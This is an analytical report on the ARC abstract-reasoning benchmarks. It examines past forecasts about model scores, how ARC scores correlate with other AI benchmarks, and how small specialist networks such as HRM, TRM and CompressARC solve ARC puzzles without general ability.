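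o3 disproved the hypothesis only if its method doesn't count as a new idea. Chollet thought it did count, reasonably, since scaling alone hadn't worked. But Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* shows how people understood the claim in 2024, and o3, the system that broke through, was a language model with a new kind of training. Anyone who concluded from the flat scores that language models were years from solving ARC would have been wrong within months.

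The cost estimates became outdated just as quickly. In a paper describing ARC as of 5 December 2024, Chollet and colleagues estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by testing about 100 million programs per puzzle. That would have cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Two weeks later, o3 scored 87.5% at a cost that ARC Prize now puts at $456,000. A year after that, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, or less than $1,200 for 100 puzzles.

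Chollet's next forecast was more accurate. Based on early tests, he thought o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing power, and the released o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting. He also correctly expected costs to fall dramatically "over the next few months and years".

In spring 2025, one sceptic of near-term AGI called that 3.0% score clear evidence that the best models had far less general intelligence than people. He predicted that models would be only somewhat better in two years, and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best gauge of progress towards AGI he knew of.

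The first claim was reasonable, since typical people scored 60%. The forecast did badly by the measure he had recommended, because the best score on the leaderboard reached 84.6% in less than a year. He had said in advance that solving ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't make a system AGI, so he can consistently still believe that AGI is far away. But if a low score counts as evidence that AGI is far away and a high score doesn't count as evidence that it is near, the leaderboard was never a good measure of how close AGI is.

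His mistake was to infer from a score near zero how far models were from solving the puzzles. A model that scores 3% can't yet do them, but the score doesn't show how much it would have to improve. In the eight-step example, models with 60% and 70% reliability per step both score close to zero, though the second is much closer to success. An index that combines many benchmarks of varying difficulty, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is usually a better guide to the pace of progress. It largely avoids this problem because some of its tests are always at a difficulty where models' scores differ.

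ARC was more useful for noticing that the kind of progress had changed. Between GPT-4o and o3, a combined index would mostly have shown models getting better, as they had for years. The large jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores made it clear that reasoning models could do something that years of scaling had barely improved. But earlier scores gave no sign that this jump was coming, and hardly any sign of the later jump on ARC-AGI-3. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and by the end of July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

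## Do models that score well on other benchmarks also score well on ARC?

General-purpose models that score well on other benchmarks usually score well on ARC too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 such models on 133 benchmarks. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tend to rise with general capability, as scores on all the other benchmarks do. So the strongest claim for a separate ability, that ARC scores are unrelated to other scores, is wrong for today's models. It is harder to say how much of the variation in ARC scores general capability leaves unexplained, because most published analyses summarise dozens of benchmarks together and report little about ARC itself.

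### How well benchmarks agree in general

Epoch AI compared AI benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models, regardless of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation across all pairs was 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this means that a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the second about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

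Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. This means that two benchmarks put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order if they share a category, and about 75% if they don't. (Epoch AI swaps the two correlations in one passage, probably by mistake, since coding tests should agree better with each other than with mathematics tests.) Sharing a subject therefore makes surprisingly little difference. If ARC were a typical benchmark, it would correlate at roughly 0.7 with coding tests, even though its puzzles contain no code.

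These medians don't show that ARC is typical, though. Some of the correlations are also very uncertain, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated tests have a 12% chance of a rank correlation of 0.7 or more.

Benchmarks also differ in how widely the release dates of the models they cover are spread, and a wider spread pushes correlations up. The research group METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 is closer to Fiction.liveBench, because only recent models score well above zero on it. A fairly low correlation for ARC-AGI-2 would therefore be weak evidence that it measures something different.

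### Why ARC's correlation with a general index is partly circular

Comparing ARC with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on any one other benchmark. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the score it expects from a model with a given ECI. In its simplest form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − d)))

where C is the model's ECI, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 12% on it, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 88%.

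If ARC depended only on general capability, models' ARC scores would lie close to the curve that relates them to ECI, apart from random error. This would be true even if the curve were steep, although a sharp rise in scores over a small range of ECI can make a benchmark look as if it depends on a new ability. If ARC also depended on something else, models with the same ECI would often have very different ARC scores.

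Epoch AI reports that individual benchmarks correlate with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at between 0.46 and 0.96, with a median of 0.90. In its summary, it doesn't name the benchmarks at the bottom of that range. Even a high correlation for ARC would be partly circular, because Epoch AI includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in the index.

Because the index includes ARC, the two could correlate even if ARC had nothing in common with the other tests. If an index is the plain average of k unrelated tests, each test correlates with it at 1/√k. With 39 tests, the number in the index in 2025, that is only 0.16. But Epoch AI calculates an ECI for any model with at least four benchmark scores, and with four tests the correlation is 0.5. A correlation of 0.46 could therefore come almost entirely from the overlap if most models had few other scores. The real index isn't a plain average, so these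 figures are only a rough guide. Epoch AI could remove the problem by recalculating the index without either version of ARC and comparing ARC with the result.

### No ARC component in Epoch AI's data

If ARC and a few related tests measured a distinct ability, that ability might appear in a component analysis as a second pattern in the scores. Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI found a second pattern, but it seems largely unrelated to ARC.

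His first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all the benchmarks. He then compared the size of each component with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the rest were no bigger than noise would produce. The second component separated Claude models from OpenAI's, with its largest weights on office and computer tasks in one direction and on video, vision and very hard mathematics in the other.

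Burnham's analysis had little chance of finding an ARC factor. It included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which should have excluded ARC-AGI-1, created in 2019. Burnham could have counted the semi-private tasks that ARC Prize introduced in 2024 as a new benchmark, but that would be a judgement call. If ARC-AGI-1 was excluded, only ARC-AGI-2 could remain, and one test isn't enough to establish a factor.

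Burnham's published weights also limit how much ARC-AGI-2 could have contributed to the first two components. The 12 largest weights in the first component run from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, and their squares add up to about 0.80 out of a total of 1. ARC isn't among them, so if ARC-AGI-2 was in the analysis, its weight on the first component was at most 0.19. By the same reasoning, its weight on the second was between -0.26 and 0.26.

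ARC-AGI-2 could have a low weight on the first component even if it doesn't measure a separate ability, because most models scored close to zero on it when Burnham did the analysis, and a test that nearly every model fails can't contribute much to any component. Burnham also filled in missing data using similar cases, which tends to make a benchmark with a lot of missing data look more like the others than it is.

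### Two numbers for 133 benchmarks

The data that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are more useful here because their 133 benchmarks include both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though not ARC-AGI-3. Testing a new model on dozens of benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars, so they wanted to know whether companies could run a few and predict the scores on the rest.

The scores come from companies' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards as of May 2026. They cover 84 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 133 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the 2,604 scores fill 23.3% of the table of models by benchmarks.

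Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers per model largely determine its benchmark scores. In terms of the factor model, these numbers are the model's levels on two factors, and each benchmark has a loading on each factor. They give two main pieces of evidence for this conclusion.

The first comes from hiding some of the scores and predicting them with different numbers of factors. With too few factors, the predictions miss real differences between models, and with too many they fit noise. Two factors gave the smallest errors. The result held up, at least with scores converted to log odds, in a test that removed the 17 newest models from the data and predicted each one from older models and some of its own scores. So it probably isn't due to near-copies of the same model.

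For the second, they looked for blocks of the table with no gaps and calculated how much of the variance the largest components explain. The last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the maximum number of components a block of that size can have.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components | Most components possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
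| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Scores from six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two components are bound to capture a good share of the variance. The blocks are small because few models have scores on the same long list of benchmarks.

More importantly, two components could explain over 90% of the variance even if ARC were completely unrelated to the other benchmarks. If 13 benchmarks had equal variance, and two shared factors fully determined 12 of them but had no relation to the last, those factors would still explain 12/13 of the total variance, or 92%.

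### Where ARC falls among the 133

ARC's loadings are more informative than the total. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole table using two factors and then examined the components. All 133 benchmarks load on the first component in the same direction, with loadings from 0.042 to 0.097. If every benchmark counted equally, each loading would be 0.087. This component ranks models by overall strength, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the top and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, at the bottom.

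Both versions of ARC therefore have a loading of at least 0.042, about half what it would be if all the benchmarks had equal loadings. Neither version is among the five benchmarks with the lowest loadings, which include tests of safety, document reading and finding details in very long texts. They are also not among the five highest, so ARC looks like a fairly ordinary measure of general capability on this component.

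The filled-in table calls for caution because more than three quarters of its scores are predictions. Those predictions assume that two factors explain everything, which makes benchmarks look more alike. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the first component with only the real scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it, very likely including both versions of ARC.

The second component separates coding and long-text benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. It doesn't measure overall strength, since some older Claude models score high on it and GPT-5.4 scores low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that it may partly reflect how much a model trained on tasks like those in each benchmark. ARC isn't among the five benchmarks at either end of this component.

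This does not rule out a separate factor for ARC. The two versions of ARC make up only 2 of the 133 benchmarks, or 1.5% of the total variance if each benchmark counts equally. If half the variance in both came from an ability that nothing else in the table measures, a factor for that ability would explain only 0.75% of the total. An analysis that keeps two factors would discard it, and adding a third would hardly improve the predictions for the other 131 benchmarks.

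These data are strong evidence against an ARC loading of zero, but weak evidence against a distinct ARC factor. Such a factor would be hard to detect because the 133 benchmarks include many tests of mathematics and coding, but hardly any tests of new problems other than ARC.

### How well can other scores predict ARC?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built a program, BenchPress, that predicts missing scores. It first converts each score s into log odds, log(s / (100 − s)), so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. It then adds an overall average, adjustments for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is, and a correction based on two factors.

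When half of each model's scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average would miss by about 10 points. When the test was repeated on an August 2026 version of the data with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

ARC scores are probably harder to predict than scores on the typical benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger prediction errors on benchmarks where models' scores are more spread out, and ARC-AGI-1 scores run from about 5% for GPT-4o to over 90% for the best recent models. But a wide spread makes errors in percentage points larger on any benchmark, so an 8-point error on ARC-AGI-1 may be no worse, relative to the differences between models, than a 3-point error on a test where nearly every model scores between 70% and 90%.

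The data also mix scores from different sources, and these scores often aren't comparable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that using a different harness can change a score by more than five points, and that the scores companies report for their own models may be too high. Some of the 4.6-point prediction error therefore comes from errors in the scores themselves, which no predictor could remove.

### Why ARC-AGI-1 is one of the five best probes

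Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the most useful benchmarks to run on a new model, which they call probes. They added probes one at a time, always choosing the benchmark that most reduced the median error over all 2,604 scores. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces rating (from programming contests), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1. With these five scores for each model, where available, BenchPress had a median error of 3.93 points.

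Adding the best benchmark at each step doesn't always lead to the best set of five, so they also tried all 142,506 possible sets of five from a shortlist of 30 benchmarks, and the same five came out best.

ARC-AGI-1's selection as a probe could be evidence that it is an excellent measure of general capability or, equally, that it measures something other benchmarks miss. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count a probe's own scores as predicted with zero error, so a benchmark can be chosen because it helps to predict other scores or because its own scores are hard to predict.

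Suppose we predict nine scores with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, so the median error is 5. Running one candidate probe would reduce the two largest errors, 8 and 9, to zero but wouldn't improve any other prediction. The errors would then be 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the median would fall to 3.

Running another candidate removes only the two smallest errors, 1 and 2, but knowing its scores reduces each of the other seven by 2 points. The remaining errors are again 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the search would rate the two candidates equal, even though the first is unrelated to the other benchmarks and the second is very informative about them.

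The zeros can have only a limited effect for ARC-AGI-1, which has at most 84 scores, one for each model. Counting those scores as perfectly predicted affects at most 3% of the total. But the first four probes had already made the easy gains, so a small advantage may be enough for a benchmark to be chosen fifth. Noise can produce that advantage. If ARC-AGI-1 scores were partly random, no other benchmark would predict them well, so measuring them directly would improve the search's result.

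When Zeng and Papailiopoulos allowed only cheap benchmarks in their step-by-step search, the best five didn't include ARC-AGI-1, Humanity's Last Exam or Codeforces, and the median prediction error rose only from 3.93 to 4.55 points. So cheaper tests can replace most of whatever ARC-AGI-1 adds to the prediction of a typical score.

They also looked for the probes that best preserve the order of models on each benchmark, counting only pairs of models at least five points apart. The first seven choices included neither version of ARC. ARC-AGI-1's absence would be a bit surprising if it were an unusually pure measure of general capability, though other benchmarks could provide much the same information.

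ARC-AGI-1's place among the five seems to come from both effects. Repeating the search without counting each probe's own scores in the error would show how much of ARC-AGI-1's advantage comes from predicting other benchmarks.

### What "no good substitute" means

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured errors as percentages of the true score, their search chose ARC-AGI-1 fifth and ARC-AGI-2 sixth. In their view, choosing a second version of a test averages out noise "on an axis with no good substitute" and isn't a sign of a new dimension.

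The phrase is weaker evidence that ARC measures a separate ability than it first seems, because they use the same explanation for why one of their searches chose two different years of AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. Few people would say that AIME measures an ability that other mathematics tests miss.

They also give a more mundane reason for choosing ARC-AGI-2. Many models have very low scores on ARC, and a small error in predicting a low score is a large percentage error. Predicting 4% for a model that scores 2% is an error of 100%, while predicting 82% for a model that scores 80% is an error of only 2.5%. Running ARC-AGI-2 removes many of these large percentage errors.

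The other searches fit this explanation. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured errors in percentage points, ARC-AGI-2 wasn't among the first ten probes. Its usefulness as a probe therefore depends heavily on how they measured errors. The phrase "no good substitute" is an interpretation of that result rather than a finding from a direct test of whether ARC needs its own factor.

### ARC's closest relatives

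Zeng and Papailiopoulos also converted scores to log odds and identified the benchmark that correlates most strongly with each other benchmark. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with their closest match. The median correlation was 0.97.

Five benchmarks had no correlation of at least 0.85 with any other: a safety test, a test of finding details in long texts, a medical test, a document-reading test and a test of calling software functions. Neither version of ARC is among them, so each correlates at 0.85 or higher with at least one other benchmark. (One benchmark had too few models in common with any other, but it is unlikely to be a version of ARC, since both were useful as probes.) A correlation of 0.85 means that two tests share about 72% of their variance.

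These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that ARC has no good substitute, because the benchmark that correlates most closely with ARC-AGI-1 may be ARC-AGI-2. For the four models compared in the previous section (Gemini 3 Deep Think, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), the log odds of the scores on the two versions correlate at more than 0.99. Four models are very few, but it would be hard for any other benchmark to correlate more closely. If each version correlates most closely with the other, these results don't show how closely ARC is related to any other benchmark.

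Comparing a benchmark with many others also makes it easy to find a high correlation by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required two benchmarks to have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7% chance of correlating at 0.85 or more in either direction. If a benchmark is compared with 20 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one correlation is that strong is about 75%.

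Their own example is a correlation of 0.99, across five leading models, between GDPval, which tests office work, and WideSearch, which tests gathering information from the web. They warn that this figure reflects which models happened to have both scores. More models have probably been scored on both ARC and other popular benchmarks, so chance should affect those correlations less. The most useful correlation would be between ARC-AGI-1 and the non-ARC benchmark it correlates with most strongly, calculated on models from the same period.

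### The wrong ARC in earlier studies

Several earlier studies found a strong general factor in AI models, but they provide little evidence about Chollet's puzzles. A 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the general factor explained 85% of the variance, though other papers that cite the study give 66%. The "ARC" on that leaderboard was the AI2 science test, not Chollet's puzzles.

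*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* probably used the science test too. Its results for the most recent period come from only four models, which is too few to tell whether the general factor has changed.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* is more relevant because it tested models on card sorting as well as Raven's-style matrices. In card sorting, the test-taker has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes, which doesn't require finding patterns in a grid.

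The general factor in that study, which accounted for 75% of the variation, can't show whether ARC has a factor of its own, for the same reason Zeng and Papailiopoulos's totals can't. But scores for the same models on matrices, card sorting and both versions of ARC would allow a much better test than any analysis so far.

### One model can have several ARC scores

Correlations also depend on which ARC score researchers use for each model, because a model's score can change with its reasoning setting. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, quotes ARC Prize's results from spring 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting. That was 20 points ahead of the smaller o4-mini at low (21%) but level with o4-mini at medium (41%).

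Zeng and Papailiopoulos deal with this by choosing one setting per model, usually the one its maker emphasises. But they take each score from wherever it is available, and acknowledge that settings differ between sources. If a model's mathematics score comes from a company's announcement at a high setting and its ARC score from ARC Prize's leaderboard at a lower one, the model will look worse at ARC than its mathematics score suggests. A gap of 20 points is more than four times BenchPress's typical error. Mismatches like this make ARC look more separate from other benchmarks than it is.

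Researchers could avoid this problem by using the same reasoning setting for every test. They could then compare ARC-AGI-2 scores with a general index that excludes ARC, for models released within a few months of each other. The best models went from near zero to high scores on ARC-AGI-2 so quickly that they provide few useful data points, but weaker models still score in the middle of the range.

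### Only general-purpose models are in the data

All these analyses leave out systems that have been tested on little besides ARC. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with at least 15 benchmark scores, Burnham required eight, and Epoch AI requires four for an ECI. These minimums are reasonable, since a model's general capability can't be estimated from one test. But they exclude programs such as icecuber, which solves only grid puzzles and so can't be scored on coding or science benchmarks.

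Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. If the comparison included many specialised ARC solvers, which would score near zero on other benchmarks, the correlation between ARC and those benchmarks would fall. The high correlations come from models whose developers were trying to improve many abilities at once, so they don't show that a system needs those other abilities to do well on ARC.

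## Can a system solve ARC tasks and do little else?

A system can solve ARC tasks and do little else, at least when the tasks are static puzzles. Researchers have built small networks that solve more than half of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but can't read a sentence or write a line of code. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require general ability. These networks don't show whether general-purpose models also solve the puzzles in a narrow way.

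### Searching through hand-written operations

The earliest successful specialist was icecuber, the 2020 program that searches combinations of grid operations its developer wrote by hand. Such a search might crop a demonstration's input to its largest object, mirror the cropped grid, and compare the result with the demonstration's output. If a combination reproduces every demonstration, the program applies it to the test input.

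Searching through sequences of operations works well only when the rule is short. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three, but a trillion sequences of six. Much of the insight behind icecuber's score of about 20% came from the developer, who decided which operations would be useful for ARC puzzles.

### Specialists that learn

Newer specialists learn from each puzzle's demonstrations instead of assembling a rule from a list, and many do so through test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. NVARC, the best entry in the 2025 competition, also used it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that NVARC solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task and relied heavily on generated puzzles.

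Networks that start with random settings and train only on ARC-like puzzles are clearer evidence than systems like NVARC. Those systems start from a pretrained model, and that earlier training may help them.

The best known of these systems is HRM, introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). It has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a design inspired by the brain, with two connected parts, one for slow planning and one for fast, detailed computation. HRM attracted a lot of attention for scoring about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

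In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 2% on hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of HRM to find out which ones affected its score. An ordinary network of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM on the public tasks, so the brain-like design contributed little. Having the network revise its answers contributed much more. A single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

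The most informative test changed HRM's training data. HRM normally trained on the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from a similar collection, and the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation tasks it would later have to solve. When ARC Prize trained it only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. So about three quarters of the score didn't depend on practice with other puzzles. HRM was mostly learning the specific test puzzles rather than a general skill with grids that it could apply to new ones.

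### From a task to a finished grid

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It handles a new task as follows:

1. The developer adds the task's demonstrations, but not the test answer, to the training data.
2. A program makes 1,000 altered copies of the task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping their colours.
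3. Each copy gets its own ID, which comes with 512 adjustable numbers.
4. During training, the network receives one input grid and the ID of its copy. It starts with a provisional answer and a block of working memory. It updates the memory six times, then revises the answer, and goes through this cycle three times per step for up to 16 steps. Training adjusts the network when its answer differs from the demonstrated output.
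5. For the test, the network receives altered copies of the test input with the matching IDs. The program undoes the alterations and submits the two most common answers.

The whole process takes about three days on four high-end chips.

The network never receives a puzzle's demonstrations side by side, so it relies on the numbers attached to the ID to select which rule to apply. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM blank or random IDs, and its score on the public evaluation tasks fell from 40% to zero. TRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle, however easy, until someone trains it on that puzzle's demonstrations.

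TRM also does little step-by-step work when it answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it scored 38.25% after the first round of updates and 40.5% after the last. Voting across altered copies of the puzzle helped more than the later updates did, since a single attempt at the original puzzle scored only 29.25%. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Repeated updating helped a great deal with Sudoku and mazes, but an ordinary network was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1.

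The IDs also make the figure of 7 million parameters rather misleading. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* that the IDs for ARC-AGI-1 add about 448 million more.

### How developers build in knowledge of ARC

The altered copies carry a lot of information about ARC. In the two-by-two puzzle from the start of this report, the test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner. The first demonstration has a 1 in the top left corner and an output of four 1s. Rotating that demonstration by 180 degrees and swapping 1s with 8s produces exactly the test input and its correct answer. About one random copy in 36 would contain this pair. The copy has a different ID from the original puzzle, so the network can't just look the answer up, but it has still trained on that answer. This works because the developer knew that colours and directions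 in ARC are usually interchangeable.

Developers can also build such knowledge into the network itself. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from scratch on every puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the public evaluation tasks. Its network turns a block of numbers into a full set of grids, including the missing answer, and training minimises

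description length = bits to specify the block of numbers + bits to correct errors in the known grids

A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every cell separately. The missing answer adds nothing to the length, so CompressARC submits whatever the short description produces for that answer.

Chollet doubted that choosing the simplest program would work well on ARC, but CompressARC suggests that something close to it works on about a fifth of the public evaluation puzzles. The network's design also helps a lot. If someone recolours, rotates or flips a puzzle, the network's output changes in the same way, and the network has built-in operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to improve this design by hand. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75% of the tasks. Some of that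 gap comes from CompressARC's focus on short descriptions, but much of it probably comes from what Liao and Gu knew about ARC.

A third source of knowledge is generated examples. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each puzzle as turning one picture into another. Its 18-million-parameter network, VARC, trains on about 400,000 examples, nearly all of them from programs that produce new input-output pairs for the public training tasks. The grids are placed at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas, so that the network learns to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. For a new puzzle, VARC trains on the demonstrations for another 70 seconds, then chooses its answer by a vote among its predictions from 510 views of the test input. It scores 54.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and a combination of several such networks scores 60.4%, about the same as the average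 person in the H-ARC study.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding generated examples to the training of their system, CHARM, raised its score from 64.9% to 80.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 18.6% to 37.2% on ARC-AGI-2. With longer training, CHARM reached 84.0% and 46.7%, the highest scores they list for any system trained from scratch.

### How the specialists compare

The table includes URM, another relative of HRM. The sizes are for ARC-AGI-1 and include the numbers attached to IDs. The last column uses the calculation from the score history, which treats ARC-AGI-2 as a harder version of the same test and divides each system's odds by eight.

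| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Expected on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| HRM | 475 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 8% |
| TRM | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 9% |
| VARC, combined networks | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% | 16% |
| URM | 462 million | 61.8% | 18.2% | 17% |
| CHARM | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% | 40% |

These are mainly scores on public tasks, which developers can study while they build their systems. HRM scored 9 points lower on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize considers that a fairly large but normal drop, and notes that an overfitted system might have fallen to 10% or less. CHARM's scores could fall similarly on hidden tasks, but Zhao and colleagues report no results on them.

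### Pfister and Jud's case against ARC

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argue that ARC can't measure general intelligence because all its puzzles have the same structure. A small set of operations covers the core knowledge in the puzzles, so a solver only has to find the right combination. It can also check each candidate rule against the demonstrations before it submits an answer, so it can try huge numbers of bad rules and lose only computing time.

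Many real problems are harder than ARC tasks because people often have to work out how to represent the problem before they can search for a solution, and they can't always try out wrong answers freely. Pfister and Jud give the example of a coffee machine, where pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink. They conclude that a system can pass ARC through "massive trialling" of known operations, and they think OpenAI's o3 did so.

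ARC's format makes narrow solutions possible, and ARC Prize now partly agrees. Chollet and colleagues say that engineering is the main obstacle to reaching the competition's target accuracy on the static puzzles, although solving them efficiently still requires new ideas.

But trying out combinations is harder than Pfister and Jud suggest. They say that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every demonstration, but in the two-by-two puzzle, the left-hand-column rule reproduces every demonstration and still fails the test. A solver also needs a sense of which rules are natural. And because the number of combinations grows so quickly, a search for longer rules needs good guidance about where to look. Pfister and Jud would call that guidance skill, not intelligence, if it came from training on similar puzzles, but then the guidance explains most of the success, rather than the trying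 out of combinations.

The learned specialists don't fit that account very well either. TRM and VARC train on many altered or generated examples, then produce a grid directly without testing candidate rules. They still support the conclusion that a system can pass ARC without general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of these problems, because a player has no demonstrations to check a rule against and every move counts towards the score. Pfister and Jud propose going much further and testing systems in about ten unfamiliar simulated worlds. For example, a system might be given a robot body on Mars and asked to build a shelter for astronauts.

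### Three defences of ARC

One defence of ARC is that specialist systems rely on knowledge from their developers. ARC Prize says that if a system has extensive knowledge of a task that people lack, its score measures "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge". This fairly describes icecuber and, to some extent, CompressARC. The defence also means we can't interpret an ARC score without knowing how developers built the system, which is public for TRM but not for most commercial models.

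Defenders can also point out that specialists do much worse than general models on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored 24%, while Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% a few months later. But Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of the Gemini run at $13.62 per task, about 68 times NVARC's. General models also haven't always been ahead. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's October 2025 comparison, TRM beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 44.6% to 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and by 7.8% to 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, though TRM had the advantage of being scored on public tasks.

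The table above also counts against this defence. If ARC-AGI-2 were especially good at exposing narrow systems, specialists should do worse on it than their ARC-AGI-1 scores predict. Their scores are within about 7 points of the predictions, and CHARM, which trained on examples generated for ARC-AGI-2, did better than predicted. ARC-AGI-2 seems to be harder for both specialists and general models.

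ARC-AGI-3 excludes these networks because they can only turn one grid into another and can't take actions. But that is mostly a matter of format, and developers can build specialists for games too, as they did with StochasticGoose.

One defence of ARC is that some specialised systems learn efficiently, but only within a narrow scope. CompressARC works out a rule from a handful of examples without training on any other puzzle, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. By his definition, a system can be fairly intelligent about grids and have no intelligence about anything else.

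TRM's learning method is a bit broader. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained one copy on about 1,000 very hard Sudokus and another on about 1,000 large mazes, and they solved 87.4% and 85.3% of new ones. But a person had to choose the right design for each kind of puzzle, because the design that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes and only 29.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

This defence supports the idea that ARC rewards efficient learning, but not the claim that ARC measures general intelligence. That claim holds only if systems that learn efficiently on grids also learn efficiently on other kinds of tasks.

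### Do general models solve ARC narrowly as well?

TRM shows that a narrow method can solve ARC puzzles, but we need other evidence to find out whether a particular language model uses one. Similarly, Deep Blue showed that a machine could play excellent chess without general intelligence, but this wasn't evidence that Kasparov played the same way.

General models can't be using TRM's exact method. In ARC Prize's tests, they receive all of a puzzle's demonstrations at once and answer without further training, while TRM needs an ID and a new round of training. Like the specialists, though, they could have been trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. To know how much that matters, researchers have to examine the models' training and how they reach their answers.

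Systems that solve ARC tasks and do little else make a high score weaker evidence of general ability. In an invented example, 80% of models with strong general reasoning do well on ARC, and only 5% of other models do. A good score then multiplies the odds that a model has strong general reasoning by 80/5 = 16. If developers learn to train puzzle skills into the other models, so that 40% of them do well, the same score multiplies the odds by only 80/40 = 2. For the same reason, a high ARC score was better evidence of general ability in 2020, when nobody had a good recipe for training on ARC, than it is now.

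### What specialists mean for the correlations

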